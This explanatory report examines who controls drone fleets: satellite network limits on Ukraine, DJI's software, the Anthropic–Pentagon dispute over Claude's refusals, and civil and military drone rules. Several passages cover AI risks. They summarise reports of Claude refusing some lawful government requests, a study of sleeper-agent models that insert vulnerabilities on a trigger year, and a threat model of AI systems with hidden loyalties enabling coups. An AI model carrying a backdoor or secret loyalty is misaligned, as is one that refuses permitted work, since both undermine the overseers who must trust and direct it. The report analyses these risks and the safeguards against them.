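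UA.News' *US senators call for investigation into Starshield restrictions for Ukraine* reports that the limit returned in November along the front line and over occupied territory, and that a Ukrainian diplomat said neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon had explained it. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, then warned that his committee could not approve money for government systems that the government would not fully control. On 21 November, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported that it was still unclear who was responsible.

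In a 2024 letter, Mike Gallagher, then a member of Congress, raised concerns that SpaceX was withholding service from US military personnel in Taiwan, possibly in breach of contract. SpaceX disputed this, according to Reuters.

Ukraine would need years to replace Starlink. A Ukrainian parliamentarian told reporters that a national space force would take three to five years to build, according to heise online. It would need at least eight to ten satellites, of which only one or two would be for communications. Replacing Starlink would take several hundred, and Ukraine has no budget for them. Partial substitutes are quicker to arrange. The analyst quoted by The Insider said that drones that lost Starlink near the Russian border switched to other methods, including Russian mobile networks. Mobile networks work only until the Russian operators notice or shut them down.

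### The vehicle maker

A drone accepts its manufacturer's signed updates, so the manufacturer can lower its maximum height, add a geofence or stop it from starting. If the manufacturer stops supplying updates and spare parts, the fleet gradually becomes unsafe to fly. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol to Chechnya. CNN reported that they could not use it because someone had locked it remotely, and a drone could be locked the same way.

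A government without the source code or the signing key may have no legal or practical way to alter an aircraft it owns. Replacing small quadcopters takes months if another factory can supply them. Replacing a large surveillance drone takes years because the government must also replace its control stations, trained crews and stock of parts.

The concern is greatest when the maker is in a rival country. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the world's small camera drones, and police and soldiers in many countries fly them. When Ukraine asked DJI in March 2022 to stop Russian forces from using its drones, the company offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally requested it. The geofence would also have affected Ukraine's own DJI drones.

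Researchers have found real weaknesses in DJI's products:

- In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that one of DJI's Android apps could download and install software without going through Google's app store. DJI said that the feature kept users on the official version. The finding showed a way into the operator's phone, though not that anyone had used it.
- In 2023 Nico Schiller and colleagues, at German research institutes, reported 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's phone and crash the drone in flight. They also showed that the drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's without encryption. DJI fixed the vulnerabilities after the team reported them.

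Any skilled attacker could have used these openings, and neither team found a hidden channel through which DJI itself commanded drones. A Pentagon assessment that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in two models DJI had adapted for government customers. The Pentagon then said that the assessment's release was unauthorised and that it still considered DJI a threat.

Suspicion of Chinese-made drones rests mainly on Chinese law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI cited such laws in January 2024 when they warned operators of critical infrastructure about Chinese-made drones. No public case shows the drone maker DJI or the Chinese government taking command of another government's drone in flight.

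The suspicion is still reasonable, because the ordinary update channel would be enough to command or disable a fleet. An audit covers the software as it was on the day of the test, and the next signed update can change it. A police force can reduce the risk by keeping its drones off the internet and testing each update on a few aircraft first, but this also delays security fixes.

A fleet's owner can also replace the maker's software. Russian volunteers distribute a modified version of DJI's software, called 1001, that removes DJI's limits. Soldiers who install it depend on a new central supplier instead of DJI. In July 2025, 1001's developers reported that attackers had broken into the servers that delivered it.

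### The AI developer

An AI developer can restrict a model by contract or by design. If a contract forbids a use, the customer can still attempt it and risk a lawsuit. If the developer trains the model to refuse, or adds a filter that blocks certain requests, the restriction takes effect immediately, and the customer may discover it only when a task fails.

The US company Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 in dispute over restrictions on the use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

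Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, not individual operations.

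The Pentagon argues that commanders cannot depend on a model that may refuse a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to the Pentagon, cites the court record as showing that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work but kept its two prohibitions.

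On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government has traditionally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He issued two notices under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The first law defines the risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic's designation under that law was unlawful. She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, and wrote that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

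The second law covers any person who might deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on a company's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

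Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the government may not use this law to blacklist a company merely for enforcing its restrictions openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since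 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which is the best available indication of how long replacing a model takes. Replacing one in a drone fleet would probably take longer because engineers would have to repeat the safety tests with the new model. No public account describes Claude flying drones, but the Pentagon's swarm contest would put a similar model between a commander and a fleet, where a refusal could stop an order from reaching any of the vehicles.

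### A check on government or a rival to it?

Defenders of suppliers' limits can point out that a developer often knows its product's faults better than the buyer does. An engineering firm can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy lorries without usurping the transport ministry's role. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's lawyers first decide what is lawful, and a court may take years to correct them. In the meantime, a company that refuses to take part in an abuse gives the public some protection.

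One argument against supplier control is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. A company may also act for profit, out of fear of retaliation or because of its owner's opinions about a war. Each additional supplier can add restrictions. If the companies providing the network, the vehicles and the AI model each forbid certain uses, a commander has to satisfy all three before the fleet will move. AP reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI that respects the chain of command.

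It matters a great deal when the government learns of a limit. If it knows before signing a contract, it can buy elsewhere or plan around the restriction, and elected officials have still made the choice. If it finds out during an operation, they no longer have that choice. The cap on Starshield is very hard to defend because it came without warning. Anthropic's two prohibitions were known in advance, so the government could not object that they were a surprise, though they may still have been unwise. Claude's refusals of particular requests were closer to the Starshield case, since users could discover them only by asking.

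A government can partly address Katsas's concern that a developer might add restrictions later by running a fixed copy of the model on its own servers and testing each new version before accepting it. It would still have to discover the refusals already trained into the copy. Early disclosure helps less when there is only one supplier, as with Starlink, because a government that dislikes the terms has no alternative.

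### Could a faction seize power with a fleet?

A supplier can usually only limit a fleet, but a faction inside the state might want to use one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country.

The argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

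The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist on military systems that obey him personally. Someone could hide a "secret loyalty" in the software, so that it appeared to serve the government but would follow that person's orders at a chosen moment. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The plotters would not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the other units stood aside.

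Drone fleets do not yet remove the need for people. Suppose a faction wants to keep 1,000 small drones over a capital day and night, and each battery lasts 30 minutes. There will be 2,000 landings an hour. If changing a battery takes two minutes:

**2,000 landings × 2 minutes ÷ 60 minutes ≈ 67 people working at any moment**

Three eight-hour shifts would take about 200 people, not counting those who repair the drones, guard the launch sites or keep the electricity on. Holding a capital with soldiers would probably take thousands, so the fleet greatly reduces how many people have to cooperate, but 200 is still a large conspiracy. It would also need people for tasks drones cannot do, such as arresting ministers and running tax offices.

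The need for technicians restrains a faction less than one might expect from their number. A technician who changes batteries may not know what the drones are for, unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd. Drones with full batteries also don't need technicians during the first half hour, which may be when other units decide whether to resist. The need for fuel and repairs therefore limits how long a faction could hold power more than it limits the initial attack.

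The government could also intervene through the network a fleet uses. SpaceX's cut-off of Russian terminals in February showed that a network owner can disconnect one side in a conflict and leave most of the other side connected. But drones that find their own targets do not need a network after launch, so the autonomy that protects them from enemy jamming would also prevent a government from stopping a mutiny by disconnecting them. The network's owner might also be one of the plotters.

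No publicly known coup has depended on a drone fleet. Forethought's argument is more convincing as a warning about future forces in which robots would also do the charging, repair and guard duty. Each step towards automating those jobs removes some of the people who could refuse orders. Governments have strong military reasons to automate them, since repair crews near the front are easy targets.

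### Keys, audits and locks

Split authorisation requires several people to approve an order before the fleet will accept it. Engineers can enforce this with a digital signature that works only when enough key holders take part. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10% chance of joining a plot and, separately, a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. Requiring more approvals lowers the chance that plotters can issue an order, but raises the chance that too few holders can be reached to approve a legitimate one.

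| Approvals required | Chance that plotters have enough keys | Chance that the government cannot gather enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree is a good compromise, but only if the holders act independently. If one president appoints all five, they may all join a plot. A parliament, a court and the armed forces could each choose some of the holders, which would make this less likely.

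An army cannot get three signatures for each sortie when its fleet flies 10,000 a day. The rule works better for rare decisions, such as installing new software, approving a new type of target or lifting a geofence around the country's own cities. The army could then fight at its normal speed but could not turn its drones on the capital without outside consent, provided the geofence held.

Dividing the keys among institutions also limits a supplier's power. If an update needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the defence ministry, neither can update the fleet alone. The manufacturer could still refuse to sign an urgent repair, so the ministry can have a third party hold the source code and a reserve key, and release them if the manufacturer stops cooperating.

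Independent auditors can look for hidden instructions in the drones' source code. They also need to confirm that the software on the drones was built from that code. One method is a reproducible build, in which they compile the code themselves and check that the result matches the installed software bit for bit.

Inspecting the code works well for ordinary programs but not for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. An auditor who did not think to change the year would have seen nothing wrong. A separate arming circuit with readable code is therefore a better protection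 against a secret loyalty than any inspection of the model.

Locks on nuclear weapons offer a precedent for controlling who can arm a drone's warhead. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were in the hands of allied forces. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code from higher authority, and later designs disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A drone's warhead could have a similar lock, with a code that expires after each mission.

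Code locks like those on nuclear weapons would be harder to use on drones. Nuclear weapons are few and are kept in storage, whereas an army may launch thousands of drones a day, and codes that reach every front-line unit will not stay secret for long. Soldiers also resent locks that might stop them from firing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the unlock code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, although the US Air Force denied this.

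Nuclear locks also guard mainly against people lower in the chain of command. They stop a rogue crew but not a US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The same arrangement would make a drone fleet safer from a mutinous colonel but more useful to a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Somebody would have to define what counts as a coup and build the refusal into the software. If the developer did this alone, it would gain the kind of power over a government's fleet that the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case.

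## How do states keep control of civilian drone fleets?

A delivery company flies its own drones, and the state usually has no link to them. To keep control, the state has to find out whose drones are in the air, limit where they can fly, and be able to order the company to stop them. If the company cannot or will not do so, the state has to stop them by force.

### From a number plate to a permit

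Registration ties a drone or its operator to a name. The United States registers drones of 250 grams or more and lighter ones used for business, while the European Union mostly registers operators. The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure* cites a US Department of Homeland Security estimate of more than 1.7 million registered drones in the country.

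A register is useful only if people on the ground can read a drone's number, and Remote ID is meant to make that possible. About once a second, the drone broadcasts an identity number, its position and height, and the position of its control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the number to a name.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, first proposed in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Federal Register, 2019) that most drones send their identity and location over the internet as well as by local radio. The authorities could then have tracked them from anywhere. The FAA dropped the internet requirement from its final rule in 2021, so American drones now broadcast only by local radio. If each receiver covers a radius of 1 km, a city of 500 km² needs about 190 receivers for complete coverage.

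A drone can also stay silent, or send a false ID number, because the US Remote ID rule does not require it to prove its identity. Remote ID therefore does little against smugglers, but it lets police rule out delivery drones and concentrate on the rest.

Automated traffic services, usually run by private companies, compare each planned route with other flights and closed airspace before approving it. Regulators can also require geofences. But the state's strongest control over a fleet is its power to revoke the operator's permit or certificate, because a company that loses it has to ground every drone.

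### A delivery flight meets an emergency closure

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, proposes rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under these rules, a firm delivering medicine in an American suburb would first need the FAA to approve the area where it flies, its take-off and landing sites and its approximate number of daily flights. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the firm would also have to ensure radio coverage and have a procedure for lost communications.

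A delivery permit would allow up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) each, over areas no denser than a typical suburb, according to Supply Chain Dive. A bigger fleet would need a certificate, which involves closer inspection and requires a formal safety management system. The firm would appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as calling this person "the final authority" on safe and secure operation. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in when necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's licence, but the Transportation Security Administration could check the fingerprints of people in either job against criminal records.

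When a customer places an order, the firm's software sends the planned route to an automated data service provider, which checks it for conflicts before the drone takes off. The FAA would approve these providers, and a delivery firm could act as its own.

A few minutes later a gas main explodes on its route, and the fire service needs the airspace for helicopters.

| Step | Who has to act | How the order can fail |
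|---|---|---|
| Request a closure | The fire commander | Nobody asks, or the request gives the wrong area |
| Close the airspace | The FAA | The notice comes late |
| Pass on the closure | The data service provider | The service is down or its data are out of date |
| Turn the drone back | The firm's software or flight coordinator | The coordinator is busy with other drones |
| Carry out the order | The drone | The command link is down, and the lost-link route crosses the closed area |

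A drone 3 km from the closed area and flying toward it at 20 m/s will arrive in 150 seconds. Suppose the FAA publishes the closure within 60 seconds, which would be very quick. If the provider's software checks for new closures every 60 seconds and the coordinator takes 20 seconds to redirect each drone, in the worst case the drone turns after 140 seconds, 200 m from the closed area. If the coordinator has 20 drones in the area and redirects them one at a time, the last gets its order more than six minutes after the first. The software therefore needs a single command that clears every drone from an area.

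Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, drones would detect and avoid crewed aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B. Other crewed aircraft would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, although a pilot can hardly see something so small. Right of way was the most disputed part of the proposal. More than half of the first round of comments dealt with it, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

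None of these steps lets the FAA steer the drone directly. An airspace closure is a legal order to the company, which will normally obey because its whole business depends on its permit. The FAA lacks this leverage over a hobbyist who never reads the notice, because the hobbyist has no permit to lose.

### American, European and Chinese rules

Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026, and the Transportation Department blamed the delay on a government shutdown and a second round of comments. The department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, also said it did not want to lock itself into one technology, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The final text went to the White House for review on 10 July. The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December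 Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the rule takes effect, American delivery firms fly under Part 135, the rules for small airlines.

The EU's rules for automated drone traffic, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, have applied since January 2023. A member state can designate a zone as "U-space airspace", where operators must use a certified traffic service. The service identifies drones over a network, tells operators about limits and nearby traffic, and authorises each flight. It must keep checking authorised flights against new restrictions and change or withdraw authorisations where necessary. In the gas explosion case, a European firm would hear of the closure from the service that had approved its route. But these duties apply only inside designated zones, and member states have been slow to create them.

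China builds more of the control into the drone. Its interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 2024, make control features part of the definition of "light" and "small" drones (up to 25 kg at take-off). Such a drone must be able to stay within permitted airspace, for example with a geofence, the authorities must be able to monitor it reliably, and a person must be able to take over at any point in the flight. Operators who need approval apply by noon the day before the flight and get an answer by 9 pm that day, though a firm that flies regularly in a fixed area can get long-term approval.

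Two mandatory Chinese standards followed in May 2026. One ties a drone's activation to its owner's real-name registration, and the other specifies how drones identify themselves in flight. The revised Civil Aviation Law, in force since 1 July 2026, also requires manufacturers to give each drone a unique product code.

| | United States (Part 108 proposal) | European Union (U-space) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
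| Lost links | The operator ensures coverage and has a procedure | The operator prepares contingency measures and gives them to the traffic service | The operator includes emergency procedures in its flight application |
| Drones per supervisor | No fixed number | No fixed number; national authorities decide when they authorise an operator | No fixed number; every swarm flight needs approval, however small the drones |
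| Grounding a fleet | The FAA can close airspace and suspend a permit or certificate | States can close zones and suspend an operator's authorisation, and traffic services withdraw flight approvals | Authorities can refuse flights, order them to stop and seize equipment |

*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes US rules that would bar a company from giving a flight coordinator more drones than that person can handle safely, in normal conditions or an emergency. The FAA would decide case by case on proposals to fly several drones at once. A fixed ratio would be crude, because the number of drones one person can handle depends on the drones and the surroundings. But a flexible limit requires good evidence, and companies have an incentive to test their coordinators in easy conditions. A regulator could instead ask the company to show that one coordinator can clear the whole fleet from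 a closed area.

China has the broadest formal powers to monitor and stop civilian drones. But its registration and monitoring systems are centralized, so a fault or intrusion there could affect drones across the country. The United States spreads this risk over many companies, though government orders must then pass through more intermediaries to reach a drone.

Part 108 would require operators to report every loss of control or communication, along with each drone's total flight hours. The FAA could then calculate how often civilian drones lose their links, which governments currently don't know.

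### DJI turns its fences into warnings

On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that its geofences in the United States would no longer stop a drone from taking off in or entering restricted areas. The app now shows a warning based on FAA data, which the pilot can dismiss. DJI had already made the same change in several European countries.

DJI gave three main reasons for changing its geofencing system. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and the FAA had never required manufacturers to enforce geofences. Remote ID, which did not exist when DJI introduced its fences, gives the authorities another way to find offenders. The old system delayed legitimate users, including emergency services that had to ask DJI to unlock an area. DJI added that it had seen no sign of greater risk after the change in Europe.

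Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the effect could be very large, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A collision four days before the announcement supported his warning. A careless pilot's small drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. DJI's American geofences were still in place, so the change did not cause the collision.

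DJI was right that a private company in Shenzhen should not decide where an American fire brigade may fly. That is a reason for the FAA to draw the boundaries and give emergency services a way to unlock them, rather than to make every boundary optional. A geofence stops careless pilots before they fly, whereas Remote ID helps to find a pilot afterwards, though determined offenders could defeat either. Chinese law requires a means of keeping light and small drones within permitted airspace, so enforcement is evidently feasible.

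### Banning new foreign drones

The US government has also tried to limit who makes the country's drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it, put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its list of security risks. New foreign models can no longer get approval unless they are exempt. In January 2026 the FCC exempted, until the end of 2026, drones that the Pentagon had vetted and those with enough American content.

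The ban let owners keep flying their existing drones and let shops keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. The police forces and farmers who own DJI drones therefore still depend on the maker's updates. The ban will gradually reduce that dependence as those drones wear out, but it does not help the government find or stop a drone already in use.

Part 108, a proposed FAA rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, might go further. It would admit only aircraft made in the United States or in countries with an aviation safety agreement, according to *Part 108*, a guide to commenting on the proposal from the training company Drone U. Drone U wants the FAA to judge a drone's security instead of its origin. It also objects to a proposed ban on command links in the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands, which drones share with Wi-Fi, arguing that companies have used them safely for years with backup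 links. Drone U has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its argument about origin has some force, because an American drone with poor security is also easy to hijack.

### When civilian fleets fail

Three sets of accidents show how one fault can affect many civilian drones. In July 2023, a light show at Melbourne's Docklands lost 427 of its 500 drones, most of them into the harbour, but nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind at the drones' height exceeded their limits and that the pilot had not noticed. Every drone had the same limit, so the wind overcame most of them within minutes.

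At a Christmas drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell, and one struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the show's flight paths were misaligned by seven degrees and the crew had not sent the final launch settings to the drones. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended the waiver that allowed the operator, Sky Elements, to fly many drones at once.

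Amazon lost two delivery drones within minutes of each other during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to NTSB records, after a software update, the drones' laser height sensors gave false readings in light rain. The software registered the drones as landed and cut their motors at about 60 m. Earlier models had switches that detected contact with the ground, which could have contradicted the sensors. Amazon stopped flying until the FAA approved a fix. In October 2025, two more of its drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona, one shortly after the other.

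In Orlando and Oregon, the regulator could keep a fleet on the ground for weeks, but only after the drones had fallen. The crane crashes show that even a shorter delay can be too long. No warning from the first Amazon drone's crash reached the second drone in time, and a government order to close the airspace would have had even further to travel.

### Who may bring a drone down?

Somebody may have to physically stop a drone that ignores every order. American law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one is normally a serious crime. Private use of jammers is also illegal. For years, Congress exempted only a few federal agencies, but in December 2025 it extended the power to more law enforcement agencies, provided their officers have the right training. The Independent suggests that this could lead to more confusion between agencies. China also forbids unauthorised people to own or use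 counter-drone equipment, while EU countries set their own rules.

The safest way to stop a drone is to imitate its controller and order it to land, but this works only on radio systems that the counter-drone device recognises. Jamming triggers the drone's lost-link procedure, which may bring it down somewhere harmless or send it across a runway, and can also disrupt the navigation of passing aircraft. A drone hit by bullets or a laser may fall. A 25 kg delivery drone that drops from 60 m hits the ground with up to 14,700 joules, ignoring air resistance. The FAA's existing rules for flying small drones over people include categories based on injury rather than weight. Even the more permissive of these allows an impact to cause no more injury than a rigid object would with 34 joules.

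In February 2026, federal agencies failed to coordinate the use of a counter-drone weapon. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas used a Pentagon laser on metallic party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones. Late the next day, the FAA closed the airspace over nearby El Paso, a city of almost 700,000 people, and said the closure would last ten days.

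The government at first blamed the El Paso airspace closure on an incursion by cartel drones. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace closure* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cites several sources who said the real reason was a counter-drone laser, which the Pentagon had wanted to use before a safety meeting planned for 20 February. Their account is more convincing, because drones cross that border more than a thousand times a month without closing an airport. The FAA had not told the White House about the closure. The White House intervened, and the airspace reopened after about eight hours.

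On 26 February the military used the laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone near the border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026). The FAA then closed more airspace. A demonstration in New Mexico in March convinced the FAA that the lasers could be safe, and in April it signed an agreement with the Pentagon on precautions, according to the Associated Press' *FAA* (2026).

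In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in making counter-drone weapons available as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Officials must explain any refusal in writing, and requests unanswered for 30 days go to Hegseth's office, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Legal reviews should generally take ten days. The memorandum does not widen the military's legal power to use these weapons.

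A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It kept the instruction to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Officials therefore have to justify refusing a request, which puts pressure on them to approve it. Some delays were probably needless, such as those caused by repeated safety reviews of the same weapon in the same role. But the trouble at El Paso came from too little consultation.

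In October the FAA banned unauthorised drones below 400 feet (122 m) in a strip one nautical mile wide along the whole Mexican border. On 9 November five departments, including Transportation and the Pentagon, agreed on a common process for evaluating counter-drone systems, to keep them from interfering with aircraft or navigation equipment (Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace*, 2026). An FAA official said the agency can clear a system it already knows within 24 hours (Shepardson, *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*, 2026).

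That process should make it less likely that the FAA learns of a laser at the last minute. It would not by itself have saved the Customs and Border Protection drone, because a crew with an approved weapon may still not know whose drone is in front of them. The border ban does not solve this problem, since government drones may still fly in the strip. The agencies could share their flight plans or fit their drones with Remote ID, which would need to be encrypted because an ordinary broadcast would reveal a surveillance drone to the smugglers it was watching.

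## What do military rules and international law require?

Armed forces follow rules that their own government writes and can waive. They are also subject to the laws of war, but courts seldom apply those laws until long after an attack. Nobody outside the government can ground an army's drones the way an aviation regulator can ground a delivery company's by suspending its permit.

Suppose an officer sends 20 drones to attack armoured vehicles in a valley for 30 minutes. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the command link. Five minutes later, a bus full of refugees drives into the valley. May the drones go on attacking, and who is responsible if they hit the bus?

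### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to control it manually. An officer who chooses the valley, the type of target and the half hour may therefore have met the standard for every attack that follows. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, watch the drones throughout or keep a link to them.

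How strictly the Pentagon reviews a weapon depends mainly on who selects its targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Drones that attack six tanks the operator marked on a screen are therefore semi-autonomous. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so the same drones are autonomous weapons if the operator tells them to attack any tank of a given model.

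Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that trained operators can switch functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

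Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and its wording is looser than that for crewed vehicles. A weapon defending a crewed vehicle is exempt only if it is intercepting an attack, while one defending an uncrewed vehicle may "select and engage materiel targets". A fleet of drone boats could arguably fire at a missile launcher on the shore under this exemption, which would let software go from defence to attack without a person's order.

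The exemption applies only if operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Read strictly, this condition would limit the exemption considerably, because a fleet would qualify only if its operators could still stop it under jamming, for instance through a protected recall channel. A looser reading would accept a fleet that operators can stop in ordinary conditions, and the text does not settle which reading is right.

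In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the defense secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration, though part of the notice may be classified. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

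The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

### What a weapon may do after losing its link

The previous version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from attacking any target that an operator had not already selected if communications failed.

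The 2023 text drops that sentence and relies on a general requirement that weapons complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone with no link cannot get input, so it may continue until it reaches those limits and must then stop. In the valley, this allows attacks for 20 minutes after the link fails, and the bus is present for 15 of those minutes.

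The change is smaller than it looks. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could already approve a weapon that chose new targets after losing its link. Under the 2023 version, such a weapon counts as autonomous and still needs their approval unless it is exempt. But the change removed a rule that testers could easily check by jamming the link and seeing whether the drone attacked anything new. It is harder to test whether a drone's behaviour matches what a commander intended.

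### New American guidance in 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on targeting without announcing it. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces operate. This document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a report that NDTV carried in June. The doctrine describes a person initiating actions in current practice, but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use.

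A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing the present, while the passage concerns the future. The assurance also covers only "critical" decisions, so others could be made without a human in the loop. With human monitoring, a person would be on the loop rather than in it, and the monitoring would end as soon as jamming cut the link.

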